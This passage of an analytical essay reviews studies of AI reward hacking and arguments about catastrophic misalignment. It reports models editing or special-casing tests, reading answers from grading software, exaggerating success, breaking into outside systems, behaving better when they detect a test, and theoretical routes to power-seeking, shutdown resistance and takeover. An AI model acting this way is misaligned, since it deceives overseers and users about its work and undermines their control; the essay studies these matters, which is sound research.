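| An explanation that the work would help Alzheimer's researchers, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

The smaller differences may be due to chance, but no instruction brought the rate below 70%. If the cheating had come from not knowing what the designers wanted, at least one of the instructions should have reduced it a great deal. But the instructions left the model to decide what counted as cheating, and it might have classed its method as a clever but legitimate solution.

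Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed most of that ambiguity. They took programming tasks that come with a written description and a set of tests, and altered the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A model can therefore pass only by violating the description. They told the models to prioritize the description over the tests and not to change the tests.

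GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on repairs to real software when one expected answer in each was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of small, self-contained programming puzzles with one wrong expected answer. These figures come from the strictest of several prompts, which told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. The table shows the effect of that prompt on tasks with contradictory tests, and the effect when Zhong and colleagues also let the models end a task by asking for human help.

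| Tasks | Change | GPT-5 | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small puzzles | Loose prompt to strictest prompt | 92% → 1% | o3: over 85% → 33% |
| Software repairs | Loose prompt to strictest prompt | 66% → 54% | Claude Opus 4.1: 55% → 50% |
| Software repairs | Adding a way to ask for help | 54% → 9% | o3: 49% → 12% |

On the puzzles, GPT-5 behaved almost as Agent A would. It stopped cheating once someone told it what to do about a contradiction. On the software repairs, nearly the same instruction made little difference, although GPT-5 presumably understood it equally well. Those tasks take longer, and a model that keeps submitting solutions is repeatedly told that it has failed. Allowing repeated submissions raised cheating on the contradictory repairs from 33% to 38% across all the models.

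The effect of the option to ask for help is harder to explain with either agent. The models learned little new from it about what people wanted, so it should not have helped a system that was merely mistaken. But a system that cared only about passing would not have taken an option that meant not passing. GPT-5 and o3 seem to have preferred passing to failing, but preferred an honest exit to either. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

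The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by changing the tests, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding because the instructions specifically forbade it. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code that recognised them or interfered with the comparison, which technically obeyed that rule. Making the tests read-only stopped the first kind of cheating but not the second. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models then also did worse on ordinary tasks.

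Later models have also disobeyed direct instructions. According to Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR's 2026 risk report describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole after being told not to cheat or use workarounds. Rogero notes that models sometimes mention such an instruction in their written reasoning and then disobey it.

### Twenty-two models under three sets of rules

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, reports the largest version of the plain-instruction test. It covers 22 models, each given 23 hacking puzzles in which the model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text called a flag. The models could search the web, where people had published solutions, and could sometimes look for the answer in the software that ran the test.

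Each model faced the puzzles under three conditions. In the first, nobody mentioned cheating. In the second, a plain rule required the model to solve the puzzle legitimately, without searching for the solution or reading the flag from the testing software. In the third, a stricter rule listed the forbidden actions in more detail and made any of them an automatic failure, even with the right flag. An AI judge, a search for telltale patterns and human reviewers checked every attempt. The table gives the share of puzzles on which a model tried to cheat, whether or not it succeeded.

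| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Rule with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | no valid run | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The plain rule nearly halved cheating on average. Claude Opus 4.8 is the clearest case. Without a rule, it solved 8 of the 23 puzzles honestly and passed another 11 by cheating. With the plain rule, it solved 20 honestly. These must include at least 8 of the 11 it had cheated on, so it hadn't cheated on those for lack of ability. It may have thought looking up the answers was an acceptable way to find a flag, since nobody had told it not to, and it mostly stopped once told.

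Claude Opus 4.6 fits that explanation poorly. The plain rule did not change how often it tried to cheat, but the rule with a penalty nearly ended its attempts. It solved 12 puzzles honestly under the plain rule and 17 under the penalty, so it could probably have solved more of them honestly all along. Gemini 3 Flash cheated on 7 puzzles before it received the plain rule and 16 after, but on none when cheating meant failure, which is how Agent B would respond to an audit.

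The third condition added both a penalty and a more exact list of what was forbidden, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A model that had misunderstood the plain rule might have needed only the list. Testing the detailed list without the penalty would help separate the two effects. Kouremetis and colleagues also ran each model on each puzzle only once per condition, so chance may explain part of a jump like Gemini's.

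Even with the penalty, eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating. They also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing software. The researchers take this to mean that instructions redirect a model's tendency to cheat but don't remove it.

### Telling a model that the hack is allowed

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published a study in which they taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat on the tasks. It also began to misbehave in other ways, including deception and attempts to sabotage safety research. According to Rogero, further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

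*Inoculation prompting* worked better. The researchers told the model during training that cheating on these tasks was acceptable. The model could still learn to cheat, but cheating no longer violated an instruction, and it led to much less misconduct in other situations.

Permission to cheat changed what the model later did elsewhere, even though the tasks and the rewards for cheating were the same. If training had only strengthened particular actions, or made the model want its reward, permission should have made little difference. What the model believed people were asking for apparently affected the motives it acquired. This supports the view that knowing and wanting are not entirely separate in a language model.

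But permission does not produce the working software that the model's users will still want. It removes the conflict by changing the request to match the reward. Rogero adds that researchers poorly understand why the method works and have found gaps in it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the wider misbehaviour, so a model may seem fixed until a situation that resembles its training triggers the misbehaviour again.

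### Whether more capable models cheat more

The studies conflict on whether cheating declines or increases as models improve. It should decline if it is a mistake about causes, and increase if capable models pursue the score and find more ways to raise it.

| Study | What happened as capability rose | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | The true reward often fell | Four of nine flawed rewards |
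| Zhong and colleagues | Cheating generally rose | Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Cursor, in Rogero's survey | Cheating generally rose | GPT models |
| SpecBench, in Rogero's survey | Cheating fell | None mentioned |
| AISI | No clear trend | |

The last row comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which studied its own tests of hacking ability. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time. The institute concluded that how often a model cheats depends substantially on the details of its training, including training aimed at good behaviour, and not on capability alone.

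Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tasks. Suppose a model cheats only when it is stuck. Then

cheating rate = s × c,

where s is the share of tasks on which it gets stuck and c is the chance that it cheats when stuck. If a better model gets stuck on 10% of tasks instead of 40%, and c stays at one half, its cheating rate falls from 20% to 5%. Its motives have not changed at all. On harder tasks s goes back up, and so does the cheating. Rogero cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks cheated on harder versions of them.

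Impossible tasks avoid this problem because every model is stuck on all of them, so the cheating rate measures c directly. A rising rate on these tasks, which Zhong and colleagues mostly found, is therefore stronger evidence than a falling rate on ordinary tasks. But cheating on an impossible task also takes skill, and a weak model may fail to cheat because it can't work out how.

The Dreadnode figures show how the effect of an instruction varies with capability. Under the strictest rule, five strong models each passed at least 14 puzzles, and six weak ones each passed no more than four. With no rule, the strong models tried to cheat on 39% of puzzles on average, and the weak ones on 28%. Under the strictest rule, these rates fell to 4% and 17%. These are small groups from a few companies, but the pattern suggests that capable models are at least as inclined to cheat without a rule and much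 better at stopping under a strict one. Better understanding of either instructions or penalties would produce this pattern.

AI systems' methods of gaming their goals have clearly become more sophisticated, whether or not they are used more often. Rogero's survey begins with a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing its race. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which knew a great deal about what determined their score, broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to find answers to the test.

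### Why some rates fell in 2026

Several developers' newest models cheat much less than their predecessors. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an Anthropic system card, compares Claude Mythos Preview with the earlier Opus 4.6 on two sets of impossible tasks. (A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a model.)

| Impossible tasks | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
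| Programming, no instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Programming, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Using a computer's screen, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 throughout, but the models differed more in how they responded to the instruction. It reduced Mythos Preview's cheating by about half on the programming tasks and by about 70% on the others. For Opus 4.6, it had a small effect on the programming tasks and seems to have increased cheating on the others. Since the tasks were impossible, the improvement can't have come from getting stuck less often.

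OpenAI reported a steeper fall. After the Hugging Face incident, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many warnings for serious misconduct as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes throughout its training, from its initial mix of training text to the grading in reinforcement learning.

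In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often different developers' models cheat. Each model ran through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with each variant repeated five times (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

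Greater capability probably does not explain the Gray Swan ranking, even though OpenAI and Anthropic also make the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was already very capable, yet it cheated more often on METR's main set of software tasks than any other public model METR had tested on them, so often that METR did not trust its measurement of Sol's ability. OpenAI released Astra, which is more capable than Sol, about ten weeks later. Between the two releases, OpenAI suffered a public embarrassment and changed its training to address the behaviour that caused it.

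Capability probably helped the training work, since it is hard to teach a model to stay within its authority if it cannot tell where that authority ends. But if the improvement depends on training aimed at the behaviour, developers who skip that training should not expect a better world model to produce the same improvement. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 appear to be examples of this.

Some of the fall may be due to models recognising tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, described as very tentative, on a task where Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

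The added line did not forbid anything or explain what the testers wanted, yet Fable 5.2 behaved as they would have approved once it learned that its behaviour was being measured. It must already have had a good idea of what they would approve of, so ignorance cannot explain most of the original 34%. On nearly all the other tasks in peralice's collection, however, Fable 5.2 hardly cheated, and its average of about 10% was a third of Opus 5.5's. The two models scored the same on Gray Swan's scenarios, which shows how much a cheating rate depends on the test.

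Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2 during safety tests and judged that awareness of being tested had influenced a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly estimates how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behavior. A few days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a similar caution that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

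Records of ordinary use are useful evidence because they do not depend on artificial tests. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found certain kinds of misconduct in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, and judged that the misconduct was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. By contrast, according to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined real programming sessions with a range of agents, often found the agents exaggerating their success, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe. An agent that exaggerates its success increases the user's satisfaction, which is a proxy for good work, without doing the work.

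### Habits, misunderstandings and unreliable explanations

A model that cheats despite a clear instruction might only be repeating a habit of making tests pass, as in Turner's account of training, rather than seeking a high score. In early 2026, several versions of ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins at odd moments. OpenAI traced this to a reward model for a "nerdy" personality, which had happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Presumably, none of these versions mentioned goblins in order to raise its score.

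Zhong and colleagues found fixed styles of cheating that also look like habits. Claude models, for example, mostly edited tests. But GPT-5 cheated far less on software repairs when it could ask for help, and a habit should not depend much on whether the model has another option. A simple habit also doesn't explain why the OpenAI model described earlier reversed its coding style when researchers changed its beliefs about its grader. The behavioral selection model's bundles of narrow motives could explain all of these results, but a theory that allows so many different motives is hard to refute.

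Some of the cheating is better explained by models misjudging what they were allowed to do. When AISI asked models about their actions, they often admitted them but called them acceptable, and the institute thinks some may really have misunderstood the rules. Such misunderstandings are easy in hacking tests, where a model must break into one system while leaving others alone. In one benchmark from Rogero's survey, models explicitly justified their actions in their written reasoning in 72% of cheating episodes, and its author suggests that models often see an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

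A model can be mistaken about its situation and also have the wrong priority. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines Claude models that broke into real outside systems after being told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task.

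Asking a model why it cheated does not settle whether it understood what was asked. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their reasoning either. A model that says it thought an action was allowed may have misunderstood, or it may be giving the excuse that people find most acceptable. AISI did find some cases in which a model asked itself in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, and these are the hardest to explain as ignorance of what was asked.

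## What the dispute means for the argument that advanced AI could cause catastrophe

A model that rewrites a test in order to pass it has not endangered anyone. The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe concerns systems with equally misplaced targets and far more power to pursue them. In outline, it has four premises:

1. The system is very good at changing the world, even when people resist.
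2. Its target differs from the intended goal.
3. Control of people and resources would help it reach that target.
4. Nobody stops it in time.

All four must hold, so the chance of a catastrophe of this kind is

P(capable) × P(wrong target, if capable) × P(control helps, if both) × P(nobody stops it, if all three).

The dispute about causal Goodhart is mainly about how likely a capable AI system is to have the wrong target. A system that misjudges causes doesn't meet the argument's premise about capability, because it keeps taking actions that don't advance its goal. Once a system judges causes well enough to meet that premise, the danger depends on its target. The two sides disagree about whether wrong targets become rarer as systems improve.

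Good causal knowledge also supports the premise about control. Money, energy, computers and other people's cooperation are robust levers on many targets, and a system that understands its surroundings will notice this whether it wants healthy patients or a high health score. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use the term "convergent instrumental goals" for steps, such as gaining resources or staying switched on, that help with a wide range of final aims. They also cite philosophers who doubt that capable systems must pursue such goals.

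### Four combinations of knowledge and target

Knowledge can be good or poor, and the target can be right or wrong.

| Knowledge of causes | Target | Possible harm | Would people notice? | Does experiment correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Intended goal | Useless or harmful action, sometimes deadly | Usually, if they check the goal itself | Yes, if the effects appear soon enough |
| Poor | Proxy | Mostly small | Crude cheating is easy to see, but the system may not have learned to cheat yet | No, it teaches the system to cheat |
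| Good | Intended goal | Bad luck, and perhaps a gradual loss of human influence | Bad luck, yes; lost influence, perhaps not | There is no mistaken belief to correct |
| Good | Proxy | Up to catastrophe | Least of all, because the measure looks excellent | No, it improves the cheating |

The doctors who suppressed extra heartbeats had the intended goal but a false belief about how to achieve it, which they corrected by counting deaths. An AI system with the intended goal and a similar false belief would be more dangerous if the harm were slow to appear, as Manheim warned, because the system might have gained a great deal of power before the harm appeared.

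A system that has poor knowledge and whose target is a proxy can look like the safest of all. In the clinic, Agent B aimed for a high score and behaved well until one experiment moved it into the most dangerous row of the table.

Well-informed AI systems with the right targets may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* divides the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people must make AI systems aim at the right things and prevent catastrophic misuse. In Phase 2, they must keep effective control of the future while AI outcompetes them in essentially every field. Failure in Phase 2 is a separate route to disaster that doesn't require anyone to mistake a measure for a goal. For example, a company whose AI faithfully serves its owners may still have no use for human workers.

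### From a covered camera to a fortress

In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter explain why an agent that has learned to keep its camera seeing a 1 forever would endanger people. Asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans might damage the camera, and using more energy can always reduce that risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth to protect its camera. If it can gain that much power, and if sufficiently advanced agents would beat humans in a direct contest, people would have no energy left to live on.

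The obvious objection to the catastrophe argument is that gaming a score takes only a small, local act. Covering a lens with a piece of paper takes almost no energy, and an agent that already receives the maximum reward seems to have nothing more to gain from conflict. Cohen and Hutter answer that the agent also has to keep the lens covered.

A simple calculation shows how much this answer explains. Suppose the agent has covered the lens and expects to keep its reward for the rest of its run with probability s. It could instead make a bid for power. The bid succeeds with probability w, after which the agent keeps its reward with the higher probability s′, and a failed bid costs it everything. The bid is worthwhile when

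w × s′ > s.

| Situation | s | s′ | Chance of success the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its owners will probably find the paper | 0.5 | 0.99 | 51% |
| Its owners rarely check | 0.95 | 0.99 | 96% |
| Nobody minds the paper | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 99.9% |

The objection works quite well for an agent that nobody would disturb, which should gamble only when it is almost certain to win. It works badly when the owners would remove the paper, because they are then the greatest threat to the agent's reward. An agent that could overpower people with near certainty would gamble in all three cases. The step from the camera to the fortress depends on an extremely strong premise about capability. A system slightly better than people at most things might do better to hide its paper than to gamble.

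The step also needs an agent that cares about the distant future. A system might care only about its current task, as Claude Mythos 5.1 seemed to when it misbehaved in ordinary use. Cohen and colleagues discuss making agents short-sighted, or training them to imitate people, as remedies, but they have concerns about both. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, gave a reason to expect far-sighted systems in a comment on Sam Clarke's essay *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020). Many people have a strong incentive to build systems that can plan far ahead about open-ended problems, because such planning is very useful for economic, political or military gain. The builders benefit at first from systems that put everybody at risk.

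Kosoy's argument gives a reason to build long-term planners, but a system can plan for the long term without having long-term aims of its own. A company could ask a system with only short-term aims for a twenty-year plan, then carry out the plan itself. But this is slow, and the company would lose business to a rival that let its system act. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people. A system concerned only with its current task may still act without restraint. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into another company's systems during a test.

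### Getting what society can measure

The first part of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a different path to catastrophe, a gradual failure across society with no single agent and no fortress. Christiano, who later co-wrote the report about the guarded vault, thought this was more realistic than a sudden attack by a malicious machine.

Christiano starts from the premise that trial and error works only on things people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants gets no quick result showing which advice was good. Christiano gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their real control over resources.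 The measurable goal in each pair is already easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for raising a number.

At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and repair it. Later, the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for people to repair by reasoning, so they leave the repairs to trial and error too, which needs its own measures. The economist Robin Hanson, who described the scenario as an agency failure, quotes some of the results in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. Corporations still make profits, but mostly by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want to do some good have advisers who persuade them that they are doing it. Police forces reduce complaints and create a false sense of security. There may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

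In this story, the public lacks causal knowledge that the AI systems may have. A system that reduces complaints may know that complaints are not crimes. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that in the most likely dangerous scenarios, very few humans understand the most important domains. Better causal knowledge would help if the public had it, but in this story it belongs to AI systems that can succeed without sharing it.

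In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, Richard Ngo took the argument to rest on political and economic competition, which pushes people into trade-offs they later regret. Christiano replied that competition need not become fiercer, because organisations with measurable goals already tend to outcompete the rest and will do so by a wider margin once those goals become much easier to pursue.

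A society that dislikes the results might still change course. Clarke lists five things that could prevent it:

- Any company or government that gives up its AI systems falls behind those that keep them.
- People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions, as Facebook did when it spent $17 million on lobbying in 2019.
- Most clear measures of progress are rising, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong.
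- Society comes to depend on the systems and can't function without them.
- The systems themselves resist attempts to change them.

Clarke compares the slow story to the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because other chiefs were getting them, and trade with the British made people better off at first. Later the British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the comparison apt, but thought that dependence and resistance were the main reasons to expect a permanent loss of control. The distinction matters because competition, lobbying and confusion also delayed action on climate change, and such delays can end. Resistance by the AI systems is a different kind of obstacle, and it brings back the premise that control helps them reach their targets, which had seemed unnecessary to the slow story.

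In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described the last stage as one in which AI systems do almost everything in the world. Humans who want to reverse the changes cannot, because almost all of the "people", as he put it, are now AI systems that don't want them reversed.

Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, complained in the comments that readers had come away thinking the slow story involved no robot armies. Christiano agreed that AI systems would probably take over by force in the end, perhaps about a year after people lost control. But he did not expect badly specified goals alone to make machines kill people in the near term, because developers can fairly easily train a system to avoid results that look terrible on video. He expected the killing to come from systems that training had accidentally made to seek influence. Shulman doubted that the intermediate stage would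 last. He argued that people who still had fairly trustworthy AI would use it to make better AI and undo the damage, while people who could no longer do that would soon lose nearly all their remaining power too.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

If nobody could specify a safe target, the premise about the target would be close to certain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind for objectives that score only outcomes. The result doesn't cover objectives that score the actions themselves, such as rewarding an agent for acting as a person would.

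In the model, the designer has a true reward function that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and writes a proxy for it before the agent has learned about its environment. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. Because the model assumes perfect causal knowledge, every failure in it is a targeting failure.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two benchmarks. The first, V₀, is the best an agent can do if it chooses its behaviour without information about the world or what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, V̄, is the best result of expertly maximising a reward that contains no information about what people want. A superintelligent robot that rearranged the world to suit a random function would probably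 destroy most of what people value, so Marklund and colleagues take V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold, V†, between the two.

Suppose the agent's expected performance is at least V†. Then the number of bits of information that the proxy carries about the true reward must satisfy

bits ≥ (1/p) × D,

where

D = V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b)), and b = V̄ + σ/2.

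Here σ measures how much the true reward varies when the agent maximises the uninformative one. p is the average chance, across the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about one exact outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome makes this average highest.

A toy version shows where the formula comes from. Every outcome is randomly assigned one of 1/p labels, and the agent discovers as it explores that only outcomes with one of those labels are possible. The designer could not know which label in advance, so for nearly every label, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first among the outcomes with that label. This needs about D bits per label, or about D/p bits in total.

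If the threshold is 0.5 and b is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. A thousand labels then require about 4,000 bits, the length of a short paragraph, and a billion labels require about half a gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They define an outcome as a whole history of observations and suggest that specifying one could take terabytes. They also suggest that a safe plan might need millions or billions of alternatives in case its first choices turn out to be impossible.

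A single safe outcome would need a terabyte of information only if safe outcomes were as rare as one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. That is believable for long video recordings, since almost every random sequence of pixels is noise, but a person can reject all the noise with one short rule. The theorem excludes such rules by assuming that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. It also assumes that what people value is independent of what turns out to be possible.

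A second theorem relaxes the assumption that values are independent. It sorts outcomes into groups and lets the agent generalise perfectly within a group, but not at all between groups. The formula is the same, except that p now refers to groups. If the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible, p does not change, so the requirement is just as large. But a rule such as "keep people alive" applies across a huge number of groups. Marklund and colleagues leave richer kinds of generalisation to later work, and human values probably have much structure that these theorems leave out. The result is therefore strong evidence that a capable agent needs a well-informed proxy, but much weaker evidence that no designer could supply one.

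Marklund and colleagues' practical example is a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and on passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A less competent agent could not have got such changes accepted. The designer can easily forbid this trick once somebody has spotted it, but they think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

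They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent is penalised for moving away from the best uninformed policy, and a number λ sets how hard it pursues the proxy despite the penalty. Then, however few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero will produce a better result than V₀. This requires some chance that certain uninformed policies are better than others. A little optimisation of a poor proxy can therefore help, even if a lot would be disastrous. The theorem does not give the right amount. OpenAI's researchers could see where further optimisation against their reward models stopped helping because they had a gold model to check against, but nobody has such a model for human welfare.

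Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. But they note that developers usually stop training early and then freeze the system. The frozen system does not explicitly maximise anything in use. Turner and Cohen disagreed about whether such a system behaves as if it were maximising an objective, and the theorem cannot settle that question. The proof also covers only a fixed proxy. An agent that keeps asking people what they want, and revises its objective as they answer, might avoid the result, though nobody has shown when it would.

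### Losing what the measure leaves out

Proxies may also fail under narrower conditions than people assume. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines an influential 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several features, all good and all competing for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. Resources used on an omitted feature could have raised the proxy instead, so an agent that maximises the proxy eventually drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

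In Neth's example, a world has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Its true value is x + y, and resources limit the features to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The world's total value therefore falls from 6 to 4.25 if it began with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

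The agent does increase happiness, which is part of the goal, so this is not causal Goodhart. The harm comes from what the agent sacrifices for that increase. Even a robust lever on something people value can therefore do harm if the system's target omits other things they value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell thought that a mathematical condition called Compactness would ensure that proxies eventually fail. Neth finds the condition too weak, because it holds in the example above even when the world begins with 2 of each feature and the proxy does no harm. Neth also finds it too strong, because it rules out any measure of value that has a lowest possible level, and proxies can clearly fail under those measures too.

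Neth keeps the conclusion but replaces the original condition with more plausible ones. The most useful, Actual Balance, requires that the world now contains some feature that the proxy omits at a level above its minimum, and that every possible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers may gain at first, but no number of papers makes up for all of them being insignificant.

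A simple proxy for human welfare would very likely leave out something of this kind. To avoid that, it would have to include air, safety and freedom, except for any that people could lose without being worse off overall. But the theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how long it takes to get there. It also assumes that the agent controls all the resources. An agent with less control might never push the omitted features very low, so the model supports the premise about the target only for a system that already meets the premise about capability.

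Neth's most practical remedy is to optimise a proxy for a while and stop as soon as things get worse. This requires a system that lets people switch it off. People must also know that things are getting worse and whether the system is responsible, so they, rather than the system, have to solve a problem of causal inference.

### Whether small failures give warning

If systems cheat clumsily before they cheat well, people should have time to notice and respond. Christiano himself made a version of this point in his exchange with Shulman, arguing that most ways of corrupting a sensor pass through intermediate stages that leave hints, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He expected people to avoid the most overt failures for a long time, and thought they would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

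Shulman pointed to an earlier essay in which Christiano had described a system that secretly works with an outside attacker to corrupt its own sensors. Christiano answered that the essay described the problem, not the most likely outcome, although he thought detection would eventually break down. He worried most about failures that would still look fine on video after things had gone wrong.

Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI took its agents' break-in as a warning and changed its training, and its next model behaved much better. But some newer models behave better when they believe they are being tested, so a test that finds no problems has become a less reliable sign of safety. Pan and colleagues also found abrupt failures in larger networks, which came with little warning.

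Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance when further optimisation becomes dangerous. Suppose a system's score is the true goal plus some discrepancy. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme discrepancies, the highest scores mostly reflect real success. If extreme discrepancies are more common, they mostly reflect error, and pushing further can make the true result worse. Nobody can measure these extremes for human welfare, because nobody can write the goal down. Maier and colleagues conclude that harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default, and that developers need a firm limit on how hard they optimise. Their case for caution is reasonable, but without those measurements nobody can show that the harmful case is the usual one.

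### Whether anyone can test the argument

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, ask what it would take to check such claims, without taking a position on whether they are true. Their hypothesis, Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, is that virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction if a system pursues it to the extreme. The hypothesis covers only the extreme case, so it does not predict that anyone will build a system powerful enough to reach it.

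They compare the problem to a dispute about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says that it will miss because the Moon moves. A model can be inaccurate in many ways and still help them, but a model with a stationary Moon cannot tell them whether Bob is right. Kovarik and colleagues therefore take a typical argument for extinction, step by step, and ask what a model must contain to test each step:

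| Step in the argument | What a useful model must contain |
|---|---|
| People cannot specify their values perfectly | "Human" and "harm" are not ready-made labels |
| A system with the wrong goal gains by disrupting its surroundings | The system can change or dismantle almost anything |
| Extreme disruption kills everyone | Some outcomes represent human extinction |
| A powerful system gets around restrictions | At least one way round exists, such as using other agents, copying itself, breaking the restrictions or doing something its designer did not foresee |

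The model must also be a serious attempt to describe reality. Each of these requirements makes the model more complicated, but a rigorous proof needs a model simple enough for experts to work out the best strategies. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk might be invisible to current scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

By this standard, the mathematical results above test only parts of the argument. In Marklund and colleagues' model, outcomes are abstract items with random values, and nothing can be dismantled or go extinct. Neth examines a model in which happiness is a number the system can raise directly, so the difficulty of defining happiness never arises. The experiments on language models involve more realistic language and software, but they give models that cheat at programming no opportunity to seize, for example, a power grid.

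Researchers can still test some premises separately. They can check whether models with more accurate knowledge pursue proxies less, and whether systems that pursue a proxy also try to gain resources or avoid being switched off. Kovarik and colleagues accept that an environment too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. But the most direct evidence would come from very powerful systems, and if the risk is real, building them to find out would increase it.
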